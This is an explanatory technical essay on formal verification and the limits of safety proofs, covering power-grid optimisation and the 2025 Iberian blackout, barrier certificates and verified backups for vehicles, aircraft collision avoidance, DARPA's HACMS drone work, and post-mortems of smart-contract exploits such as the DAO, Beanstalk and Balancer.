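Power is voltage multiplied by current, and both can vary, so the equations for power flow are not linear. Suppose a 100-volt source supplies a machine through a wire with a resistance of 1 ohm, and the machine needs 1,600 watts. If the voltage at the machine is V, the current is 100 − V amps and the machine receives V(100 − V) watts. It receives 1,600 watts at either 80 volts, where the wire loses 400 watts as heat, or 20 volts, where the wire loses 6,400. At 50 volts, halfway between them, the machine would receive 2,500 watts rather than the 1,600 it needs.

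Problems like this are non-convex, meaning that a point between two solutions may not be a solution. A solver that improves a plan in small steps can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a much cheaper one exists.

A convex relaxation loosens the rules so that this can't happen. In the example, we replace V² with a new variable W and require only that W ≥ V². The machine's requirement becomes 100V − W = 1,600, and the wasted power, (100 − V)², becomes 8,400 − 100V. Any voltage from 20 to 80 is now allowed, and the least waste is 400 watts, at 80 volts. No real solution can waste less, because the relaxed rules still allow every real solution. At 80 volts, W is 6,400, which equals V², so the relaxed solution is also a real one, and this proves it is the best.

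Relaxations don't always work so well. If another rule limits the voltage to 60 volts, the best relaxed solution wastes 2,400 watts. No real circuit could behave that way, because W would be 4,400 while V² would be 3,600, and in a real circuit the two are equal. The only real solution left is 20 volts, which wastes 6,400 watts, so the relaxation's lower bound of 2,400 watts is valid but far too low.

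Grids use alternating current, which adds variables such as reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing net work. Producing reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. High-voltage lines produce it when they carry little power. To keep the calculation manageable, many programs that choose which power stations to run treat voltages as fixed and leave out reactive power. A certificate that such a plan is the cheapest does not cover voltages, so the operator has to check them separately.

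### Neural networks that propose a power flow

Engineers can train a neural network to imitate an optimal power flow solver but answer much faster. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) points out that penalising a network during training for breaking limits encourages safe answers but doesn't guarantee them. Engineers can instead calculate the worst violation the network could produce across a stated range of inputs.

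The exact method turns the neural network into an optimisation problem. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a 0-or-1 variable can record which of the two each unit does. A solver searches the whole range for the input that causes the largest violation of a limit. If the largest violation is zero, the network breaks no limit anywhere in the range. If it is small, operators at least know how far an answer could break a limit.

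Large networks need too many of these variables, and the non-linear physics often makes the problem intractable. According to the paper, exact methods are therefore typically limited to networks of moderate size with linear constraints, and engineers apply them only after training. The paper also describes ways to reduce the worst violation during training.

An operator could use a neural network safely without such a guarantee if a program checked each proposed power flow against the equations, simulated the failure of each component in turn, and used an ordinary solver whenever a proposal failed. The advance guarantee is useful mainly because it shows how often, or how badly, proposals might fail.

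### How the Iberian grid collapsed

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by overvoltage (voltage that is too high). Earlier incidents had mostly prepared operators for power shortages.

Power and voltage oscillated across the peninsula at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the oscillations. But the lines now carried less power, so they produced more reactive power and voltages rose. When voltages dipped during the oscillations, staff had also disconnected some reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect these by hand, and by 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

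Most renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced. If such a plant absorbs 20 units while producing 100 MW, it absorbs only 10 while producing 50 MW, however high the voltage is. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW from 12:32, which pushed voltages up further. Then plants began to disconnect:

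- at 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it;
- at 12:33:16, Badajoz lost 727 MW;
- over the next two seconds, plants in several provinces disconnected another 928 MW;
- at 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe;
- at 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France disconnected;
- at 12:33:24, the grid collapsed.

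Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. The automatic defences worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for power shortages, so they cut off customers to match demand to supply. This raised voltages further, according to the Spanish operator's own account, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Over 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours.

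### The checks that the grid had passed

The evening before the blackout, a power station in Andalusia that was due to run all the next day became unavailable. Another replaced it overnight. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) says that Red Eléctrica concluded after security assessments that morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. At 12:30, 11 thermal units were running, fewer than on any other day that year, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025). After the oscillations, Red Eléctrica requested another unit in the south, but the quickest one available needed an hour and a half to start.

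Other measurements looked good. Voltages on the main 400 kV network were still below Spain's limit of 435 kV at 12:30. The grid had more than 7,000 MW of reserves that could start within about 15 minutes. The rules required only enough to cover the loss of the largest unit, about 1,000 to 1,100 MW. The grid's inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning machines to slow changes in frequency, was above the recommended level. But reserves and inertia help mainly with a shortage of power, and ENTSO-E's simulations suggest that more inertia would not have prevented the collapse.

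It is harder to say whether the grid met the N-1 rule. Red Eléctrica argues that the events went far beyond what the rule covers, and counts up to twelve separate failures. But its list includes the oscillations, generators that absorbed too little reactive power, and plants that disconnected late in the collapse. Many of these failures were connected, so counting them separately makes the collapse look more like bad luck than it was.

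*The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) simulated how much renewable generation the south could lose before voltages rose out of control. At one substation near Seville, the margin at 12:30 was 1,268 MW. The losses in Granada and Badajoz came to 1,085 MW, within the margin, but a further 550 MW lost in Seville brought the total above it. The grid could have survived any one of these losses alone. The margin would have been 2,758 MW if the five gas units that ran in Andalusia two days later had been running. The utilities Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned the study and had an interest in showing that the operator had scheduled too few units. But ENTSO-E's panel also found that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

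*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) examines whether operators could have detected the danger while ordinary static voltage checks still passed. It proposes a simulation that includes the protection devices that disconnect plants, so it can show one disconnection triggering another.

### Model gap, specification gap or broken rules

Some companies broke the rules. Several large conventional generators absorbed the required amount of reactive power less than 75% of the time, and protection devices disconnected some plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Red Eléctrica also found that renewable and similar plants did not meet their own reactive power requirements in about 22% of cases.

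These breaches also exposed a model gap. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its daily calculations always assumed that every generator would obey the rules. If so, a perfect checker using the same assumption would have approved the same plan. The operator also couldn't see the output of most small solar installations, many of which appear to have disconnected as voltages rose.

The first disconnection, near Granada, shows how much detail a better model would have needed. The voltage on the 400 kV side of the transformer was only about 418 kV. At the transformer's nominal ratio, this would give about 230 kV on the 220 kV side, but the protection device measured about 243 kV and disconnected the transformer. Transformers have adjustable settings, called taps, that change this ratio, and the tap may not have adjusted quickly enough. But other recordings from the site showed lower voltages, and the government's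 committee concluded that the device may have acted too early. The transformer's owner told the committee it had no precise record of the tap changes that day.

The rules had gaps too. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, but some plants were only required to stay connected up to that voltage, which left no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the point at which plants could legally disconnect. The rules also didn't specify how fast conventional generators had to respond to a change in voltage. Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy say that renewable plants weren't legally allowed to help control voltage.

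Limits on voltage also don't cover how fast it changes. Rouco found that voltages at a substation in Extremadura had risen and fallen by tens of kilovolts within minutes on 22 and 24 April, days before the blackout. Even on 28 April, the day of the blackout, the overvoltage was too brief to count as a voltage violation under Europe's incident classification system, which requires more than 30 seconds. The high voltage in Spain lasted 16 seconds, according to the extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

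All three kinds of failure therefore contributed, and ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of many factors. Plants that disconnected too early probably started the cascade, but the voltage limits left so little margin that a similar cascade might have been possible even if everyone had obeyed the rules. The operator's checks missed the danger because the operator assumed compliance and lacked data about much of the grid.

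The companies still disagree about who was responsible. In June 2026, Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* reported that the head of the utilities' association blamed Red Eléctrica for running too few conventional power stations and ignoring earlier warnings. Red Eléctrica blames generators that broke the rules. apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A* lists possible very serious infringements by Red Eléctrica and a nuclear operator, and possible serious ones by six other energy companies.

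### What the investigators recommended

Several of ENTSO-E's recommendations would change the specification. Spain should keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, like most of Europe, and generators should respond to the voltage itself wherever possible. Shunt reactors should switch on automatically. Defence plans should also cover rapid rises in voltage, so that they don't rely mainly on cutting off customers, which can push the voltage higher.

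A checker could easily enforce the 420 kV limit, but that check would not have flagged the first disconnection, because the voltage on the main network near Granada was below 420 kV. ENTSO-E therefore also recommends checking the protection settings at generators, studying how small solar installations behave, and investigating every unexpected disconnection, even when it causes no wider harm. These steps would make the operator's model more accurate. The panel also wants operators to track how much reactive power they can still absorb and to develop indicators that warn of rapid voltage changes.

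Spain changed its rules in June 2025 so that renewable plants could help control voltage. An ENTSO-E panel urges regulators to use incentives and penalties to make companies comply, since conventional generators had faced no financial consequences for absorbing too little reactive power. But the panel's recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

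## Proofs about aircraft, trains, cars and drones

A train or a drone is a smaller system than a power grid, usually with simpler physics and one owner, whereas a grid operator depends on hundreds of companies to follow its rules. Engineers have proved that some of these machines avoid particular dangers for as long as they run, given assumptions about brakes, pilots, sensors or other traffic.

### Keeping enough room to stop

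Suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by a metres per second every second. It needs v²/2a metres to stop. At 20 metres per second with a = 5, that is 40 metres. If d is the distance to the wall, the room to spare is:

h = d − v²/2a

The car is safe as long as h never falls below zero. Under full braking, d shrinks at rate v. The stopping distance also shrinks at rate v, because v falls at rate a, so h stays the same. A car that starts braking 50 metres from the wall has h = 10. Two seconds later it is 20 metres away, moving at 10 metres per second, and needs 10 metres to stop, so h is still 10 and the car will stop 10 metres from the wall.

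A function like h is a barrier certificate. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defines the safe states as those where h is at least zero, and requires that a system that starts in a safe state always stays in one. Instead of simulating every journey, a checker only has to confirm that h is negative in every crash and at least zero at the start, and that the controller never lets it fall below zero.

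The car doesn't have to brake fully all the time, of course. A control barrier function, which *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) describes as an extension of the barrier certificate, shows which actions are allowed. One common rule lets h shrink only in proportion to its size, for example by at most h metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the car then has these limits:

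| Distance to wall | Room to spare (h) | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | Speed up by at most 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | Hold its speed |
| 50 m | 10 m | Brake by at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake fully, at 5 m/s² |

A real computer makes decisions at intervals. If it decides ten times a second and the car could be accelerating at 2 m/s² between decisions, the car needs 42.8 metres to stop rather than 40.

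The proof also depends on the braking deceleration, a. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the car that started braking at 50 metres hits the wall at about 12 metres per second. Engineers can assume the weakest braking they expect, which is a sound overapproximation, but the car then has to leave larger gaps on dry roads too. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* shows that when disturbances push a system off course, the guarantee may hold only for a larger set of states than the original safe set, so designers need a margin.

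### A verified backup for an unverified driver

The braking rule can protect a car even when an unverified AI is driving. Every tenth of a second, a small program checks whether the car would still have room to stop if it accelerated as hard as possible for the next tenth of a second. If so, the program passes on the AI's command; otherwise it brakes. Engineers call this a simplex arrangement, in which an unverified controller runs only while a verified backup can still recover. They have to trust the monitor, the brakes and the world model, but they don't have to verify the AI, however large or opaque it is.

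Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, check a neural network controller in advance. In their main example, the network controls a car following another that drives at constant speed. They first prove that a set of permitted actions is safe. Full braking is always permitted, while other accelerations must satisfy a formula. They then check whether the network chooses a permitted action in every relevant situation. If it does, the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip.

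Recent work allows more flexible backups than immediate braking. The controller in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) predicts the machine's path over a limited period. The whole path must be safe and end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, so the machine can always finish the path and switch to the backup. For example, a car might plan to pull over and stop rather than brake in its lane.

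The arrangement only works if a safe backup exists. A car can usually stop, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air.

### Driverless metros

Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since October 1998. The supplier developed the line's safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical specification, turn it into code in stages, and prove that the code meets the specification. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes what such software has to do. The signalling part must never let two trains onto the same section of track. The onboard part applies the emergency brake if a train goes too fast, using a braking curve calculated from the slopes of the track.

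For Line 14, engineers wrote 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of ordinary code. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a 2014 mailing-list post, reports 27,800 statements to prove. People had to guide the proofs of 8.1% of them, which took about seven person-months. The proofs covered only functions relevant to safety.

Lecomte and colleagues say that nobody has found a bug in the software since the proof was finished. They work for ClearSy, which makes the main tool for the B method, so they have an interest in its reputation. But the metro's operator, RATP, gives a similar account in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), which says the software had never needed modification.

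RATP's experience on other lines is stronger evidence because it compares proof with testing. The operator used formal proof to assess software that suppliers had already validated in their own ways. According to Bonvoisin, each assessment found unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed.

The proofs assume that the hardware works and that the specification fits the railway. Software can be correct and still use the wrong slope or signal position for a stretch of track. Engineers used to spend about six months checking 100,000 such data items against 1,000 rules by hand. Once they have written the rules formally, a computer can check the data in minutes. Proving the whole railway safe is harder. Bonvoisin considered the software almost mastered but said that this was "by far, not the case for the system level".

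*Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that a signalling system developed with the B method runs on more than 100 metro lines. Metros suit the method because the operator controls the track and the trains and does not have to predict other drivers.

### Counterexamples in aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells a pilot to climb, descend, or limit a climb or descent when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers estimated how aircraft are likely to move and used a computer to produce a large table of scores for the possible instructions.

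Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked a development version of this table. They specified safety as never coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. For each instruction, they worked out where the other aircraft could be without any danger of this, and proved the result with software for reasoning about continuous motion. They assumed that:

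- the sensors are perfect;
- the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed;
- the pilot starts to obey within a few seconds and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more.

This reduced the check to arithmetic, which the researchers repeated for all 648.6 billion points in the table. Assuming a pilot delay of three seconds, they found that a different instruction would have been provably safer at 15.2 billion points, or 2.3% of the table.

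In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, is descending at the same rate. If both carried on, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But ACAS X issues a "do not climb" advisory. The pilot reacts at once and levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft pass within 67 feet of each other. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

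The percentages don't measure how safe ACAS X was. The other 97.7% of points include some where no instruction could be proved safe, such as those where two aircraft are already too close to avoid each other. Some counterexamples may also not be dangerous in practice, because the pilot in the model follows one instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its instruction a second later. The check also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

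*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre within stated limits, and identifies conditions under which the first pilot can always avoid a collision. A short formula therefore covers infinitely many possible manoeuvres by the other pilot. The limits are essential because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) re-proves one of the original results with a formula better suited to computation. It notes that the earlier models also depend on assumptions about factors such as the pilot's reaction time.

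Researchers have also tried replacing the large table with a much smaller neural network. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) showed that a version for drones is unsafe even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. Teuber and colleagues checked networks that give climb and descent instructions when the other aircraft is in level flight. They checked each of the eight possible previous instructions separately, proving the networks safe for two and finding counterexamples for the other six. In one counterexample, the network gave an instruction to climb and then reversed it, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

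These networks are research prototypes, so the results are weak evidence about certified equipment. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), for example, presents two open-source systems that are only inspired by early versions of ACAS X. In another of Teuber and colleagues' tests, a network that steered an airship did very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its range, because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

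### Drones and a helicopter under cyberattack

ACAS X is designed on the assumption that nobody is trying to cause a crash, whereas HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, dealt with deliberate attacks. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a "red team" of professional hackers first attacked an ordinary quadcopter, taking control of it in flight and crashing its operator's computer.

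Researchers then rewrote much of its software and proved three main properties:

- the software never misuses memory in the ways that many attacks exploit;
- the drone ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials;
- any valid message that reaches the drone eventually takes effect.

The red team had the source code and all the documents for six weeks but failed to break in remotely. In the next phase, it received full control of a part of the drone's computer that ran an unverified camera program. It destroyed the camera program but could not affect the flight. The part running the camera program was separated from the part controlling the flight by seL4, a small operating-system core with 10,000 lines of code and a proof of about 480,000 lines.

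The same approach worked on a full-sized Boeing helicopter. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the red team had compromised the original helicopter so thoroughly in 2013 that the team could have crashed it. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter flew its course normally.

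None of this proves that the helicopter can't crash. Most of the proofs were about software and messages, and much of the code remained unverified. The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct, and their guarantee didn't cover a jammed radio link. They also argued only informally that the proved parts made the whole aircraft secure. Fisher and colleagues warn that assumptions can fail, citing CompCert, a verified compiler. Testers found bugs in it, but only in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware.

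The programme also added a geofence, a physical rule that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The geofence is close to a simplex arrangement, and its specification is short because it concerns only the aircraft's own position.

### Cars among other drivers

"Do not collide" is nearly as easy to write for a car as for an aircraft, but a proof needs a model of other drivers. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second, and the one behind can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 90 metres to stop. If the car in front can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 56 metres before stopping, so a gap of 34 metres is enough. With a one-second delay before the second car brakes, the gap has to be 64 metres. If the car in front might also hit something and stop dead, the gap has to be 120 metres.

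A model that allows everything other drivers could do is useless for proving that a car is safe. Someone could swerve into the gap ahead at any moment, so only a parked car would count as safe. Engineers therefore have to exclude some behaviour as unreasonable, and the proof does not cover drivers who behave that way.

Perception is even harder, because nobody can specify which camera images show a person. This problem applies to hand-written programs as well as neural networks.

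Seshia and co-authors reply by starting from a safety rule for the whole car and working out what the camera system has to achieve. At 15 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 30 metres to stop. The camera system therefore has to detect anyone in the car's path before they are 30 metres away, but missing them at 100 metres does no harm. The calculation can also change how the car drives. If someone might step out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, the car has to slow to about 28 kilometres an hour.

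This makes it much clearer what the camera system must do, but it doesn't prove that the system does it. The proof has to assume that detection works or use an error rate measured in tests, and that rate may not hold in unfamiliar weather or on unfamiliar streets. Andrew Dickson uses self-driving cars and Mars landers as examples in his argument against guaranteed safe AI.

The size of modern vision systems also makes verification difficult. The largest network Teuber and colleagues had verified in 2024 had 270 units, while vision networks can have tens of millions of parameters. A simplex arrangement removes the need to verify the network that drives, but its monitor still needs the locations of obstacles.

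No operator of a driverless fleet appears to have published a proof that covers its cars from camera to brakes. Companies base their safety arguments mainly on simulation, road tests and crash records.

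## Smart contracts and the losses their code allowed

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. It holds assets and moves them according to the rules in its code. Its environment is much simpler than that of a driverless car, which has to deal with streets that nobody can describe exactly. Given the same starting state and transactions, every computer on the network calculates the same result, so researchers can copy the ledger as it stood at any past moment and replay a theft exactly.

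Smart contracts are a natural experiment in formal specification. Their terms are already code, and so is most of what affects them, so the model gap should be small. Large sums depend on them, and their failures are public. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 exploits from 2020 to 2026, in which attackers gained a total of $1.1 billion. The median gain was $49,000, and the largest was $513 million.

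### What a verifier can prove about a contract

Suppose a contract records how many tokens each person holds. Its transfer function checks that the sender has enough, subtracts the amount from the sender's balance and adds it to the recipient's. One property worth proving is that the balances always add up to the total supply.

A verifier can't try every possible history of transfers, because there are infinitely many. Instead, it covers them all by proving that the property holds when the contract starts, and that if it holds before any single call, it also holds afterwards. To prove the second part, the verifier turns the code and the property into one formula, which has a solution only if some call breaks the property. A solver may then find a solution, which is a counterexample, or prove that none exists, in which case the property holds for every caller and every amount.

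For example, a programmer might read both balances before writing either. Alice holds 10 tokens and sends 4 to herself. The contract calculates 6 for the sender and 14 for the recipient, writes 6, and then overwrites it with 14, so Alice gains 4 tokens. A human tester might never try this, but the solver checks every pair of addresses, including identical ones.

To prove that only the owner can withdraw, the verifier has to show that no call by anyone else, to any function, reduces the contract's funds. The proof doesn't protect the owner if someone steals their password or signing key.

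Such proofs are harder when a contract calls another contract whose code is unknown, because a careful verifier has to assume that the other contract could do anything, including calling the first one back. Solvers also struggle with multiplication and division of unknown numbers, so engineers often replace a complicated formula with a simpler one.

### The DAO and the agreement behind the code

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016. The fund's website said that no other document could "modify or add any additional obligations or guarantees" beyond those in the code, according to *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016).

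Members could split off from the fund and take their share with them into a new one. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used this feature to take about 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund. Suppose the attacker's share was 10 ether. The theft then went like this:

1. The attacker asked to split, and the DAO moved 10 ether into the attacker's new fund.
2. The DAO also sent the attacker a reward payment. On Ethereum, sending money to a contract runs that contract's code.
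3. The attacker's code asked to split again. The DAO had not yet reduced the attacker's balance, so it moved another 10 ether.
4. This repeated many times within a single transaction, and only at the end did the DAO set the balance to zero.

Twenty nested requests would move 200 ether to someone entitled to 10. A rule that no member can take out more than their share would have ruled this out, and programmers can satisfy it by having the contract reduce the member's balance before it sends anything. The danger was known before the theft. WithSecure (2016), a security company, says that one of the DAO's creators had written five days earlier that a similar bug in another project did not put the DAO at risk.

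In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said they had read the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting, and lawfully claimed the ether. They called any reversal a seizure of legitimate property. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days, and that developers had proposed a software change to freeze it without reversing any transactions. In July most of the network went further and changed the ledger so that investors could reclaim their ether. A minority refused and kept the original ledger, which still runs as Ethereum Classic.

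If the code was the whole agreement, there could be no specification gap, because the code can't differ from itself. The letter made this argument. But most people on the network evidently thought that investors had agreed to something else, even though nobody had written it down in a form that a computer could check. Calling something a bug requires a second statement of what the code should do, and such statements are hard to write for ordinary software too.

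### A false price from a correct pool

Many contracts exchange one currency for another using a pool of both. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollars (in practice, tokens worth a dollar each). Each trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged, at 20 million. The pool's quoted price is the ratio of the two amounts, or 2,000 dollars per ether.

Alice sells the pool 100 ether. The pool now holds 200 ether, so it must keep 20,000,000 / 200 = 100,000 dollars, and it pays her the other 100,000. The quoted price falls to 100,000 / 200 = 500 dollars. The pool has followed its rule exactly, and moving the price has cost Alice money because she sold her ether at an average of 1,000 dollars, below the 2,000 quoted before the sale.

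Suppose a separate lending contract reads its prices from this pool. Bob has deposited 100 ether and borrowed 50,000 dollars. If a loan exceeds 80% of the value of its collateral, anyone may repay it and take the collateral. At a price of 2,000 dollars, Bob's ether is worth 200,000 dollars and his loan is safe. At 500, his ether appears to be worth 50,000 dollars, 80% of which is 40,000, so his loan appears unsafe. Alice repays his 50,000-dollar loan and receives his 100 ether. She then puts 100,000 dollars back into the pool and recovers her own 100 ether, which returns the price to 2,000. Ignoring fees, she has gained 150,000 dollars and Bob has lost the same amount.

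Alice doesn't need any money of her own because she can use a flash loan. The loan needs no collateral, since the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless she repays the loan within it. Nobody else can trade between her steps, because a transaction runs without interruption. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a real theft of this kind from the lender Deus Finance, which lost $3.1 million despite at least one audit.

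A verifier could prove that the pool keeps its product constant and that the lender seizes collateral only when its price feed shows that a loan is unsafe. Both properties held throughout. The specification also needed to require that the price used be close to what people would pay for ether, but the lending contract can't observe that directly.

One remedy is to average the price over time. If Alice's trades all happen in one transaction, no time passes and the false price has no weight. If she held the price at 500 for one minute out of thirty, the average would fall only to 1,950, and other traders would rush to buy her cheap ether. But the average would also be 1,950 one minute after a genuine crash to 500, and the lender would keep accepting ether at almost four times its value.

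### Mango Markets in court

Averaging helps less against someone who can afford to keep a price high for longer. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg raised the price of MNGO, the token of the lending and trading platform Mango Markets, by more than 1,000% in 20 minutes. According to *Judge Overturns Convictions in Mango Markets Exploiter’s Crypto Fraud Case*, he then borrowed $110 million in other currencies against the inflated value and withdrew it.

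At the Mango Markets trader's trial in April 2024, his lawyers argued that the platform allowed the trades and called them a "successful, legal trading strategy", as Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* reports. The jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation, but the judge overturned all the convictions in May 2025.

The judge gave two main reasons. Prosecutors had tried the case in New York, but Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. The law firm Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that neither a contractor in Manhattan who helped detect the manipulation nor an investor in Poughkeepsie who couldn't withdraw funds was enough to place the crime in New York. On the wire fraud charge, the judge also found that Eisenberg had made no material misrepresentation. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango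 Markets Case* notes that the platform had no terms of service, no ban on manipulation and no requirement to repay loans.

So the missing rules did help Eisenberg, but the judge didn't decide that code settles every legal question. A contract's code may define what its users can expect from it, but it can't give them permission to manipulate prices elsewhere. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court treated the platform's functions as irrelevant to Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges, where he had bought MNGO to raise its price, and judged those trades by their effect on the wider market.

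### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a digital currency intended to stay worth one dollar, and its members voted on changes to the project. According to the security firm Halborn, an emergency proposal could take effect after 24 hours if it had two-thirds of the votes. In April 2022, an attacker submitted proposals to transfer the project's funds to themselves, waited a day, and then used a flash loan to acquire enough votes to approve the transfer. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

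If the other members have 100 votes between them and all oppose a proposal, an attacker needs 200 votes to reach two-thirds of the new total. Buying twice as many votes as everyone else holds would normally be extremely expensive, but with a flash loan it costs little more than a fee.

The contract counted the votes correctly. Its designers had assumed that people with a lot of votes would have a lasting interest in the project. They could have written this as a rule that a checker can enforce, counting only votes held before a proposal appeared, so that votes obtained with a flash loan would not count. The Paypers quotes the project leads admitting that Beanstalk "did not use a flash loan resistant measure". Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor said the vulnerable code differed from what it had reviewed, but the developers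 disputed the auditor's account.

The rule wouldn't stop someone from buying two-thirds of the votes and then taking everything. Company law protects minority shareholders from this with broad duties of fairness, which are much harder to write as code.

### Balancer's proofs and a rounding error

Balancer, an exchange that runs on several blockchains, is the most useful case for judging formal verification because engineers had proved properties of the contracts that later failed. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained funds from Balancer and several projects that had copied its code. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

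Blockchain programs work in whole numbers of very small units, so they have to round. The affected pools converted between tokens by multiplying by an exchange rate and dropping any fraction. According to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, a trade of 17 units in the attack, at a rate of about 1.0581, should have counted as 17.99, but the program counted it as 17. The pool therefore undercounted what the trader was taking by 5.5% and charged too little. For a trade of 17 whole tokens, each made of 10¹⁸ units, the error would be less than one part in 10¹⁹.

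The attackers had to make the pools tiny for the rounding error to matter. Balancer let traders borrow during a batch of trades, as long as they settled their debts at the end. The attackers borrowed pool shares and exchanged them for nearly all of a pool's tokens. They then made many trades of a few units each, and every rounding error lowered the program's calculated value of the shares. Finally, they bought shares at the reduced price to repay their debt and kept the difference.

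According to OpenZeppelin, four audit firms had reviewed different parts of this version of Balancer. Three of them have described what they covered:

- OpenZeppelin finished its second audit on 10 September 2021, ten days before the developers added the type of pool that most of the attacks targeted. A comment in the code had warned that rounding was harmless only if nobody changed how a certain factor worked, and the new pool changed it.
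- Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says that the firm reported the rounding problem in a related pool in October 2021, but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it. When it reviewed the affected pools in 2022, the mathematical library was outside its assignment.
- Certora, which makes a verification tool, worked on the pools in mid-2022. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) announced that its tool had proved the code correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the two companies had written.

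The theft doesn't contradict that announcement. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the main properties it had proved. Users' balances never add up to more than the total number of shares, and nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Neither property limits how much a trader pays for a swap. Certora names two others that would have caught the error:

- swapping one token for another and back again never leaves a trader with more than they started with;
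- no operation by a user reduces the value of a share.

Both are short, and a person with no knowledge of the attack could have written them. This was a specification gap, but there may also have been a model gap. Certora says it had replaced some of the pool's mathematics with simpler functions, which can hide small rounding errors. If the simpler version had used exact arithmetic, it could have passed the round-trip test while the real contract failed it.

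Balancer version 3, which the attack didn't affect, specifies the rounding direction in every calculation. Its main contract is still too complex for a complete proof, so Certora proved the round-trip rule for simplified pools and relied on tests for the rest. The three firms' accounts of the flaw agree, though all three have reputations to protect.

### A contract that worked as designed

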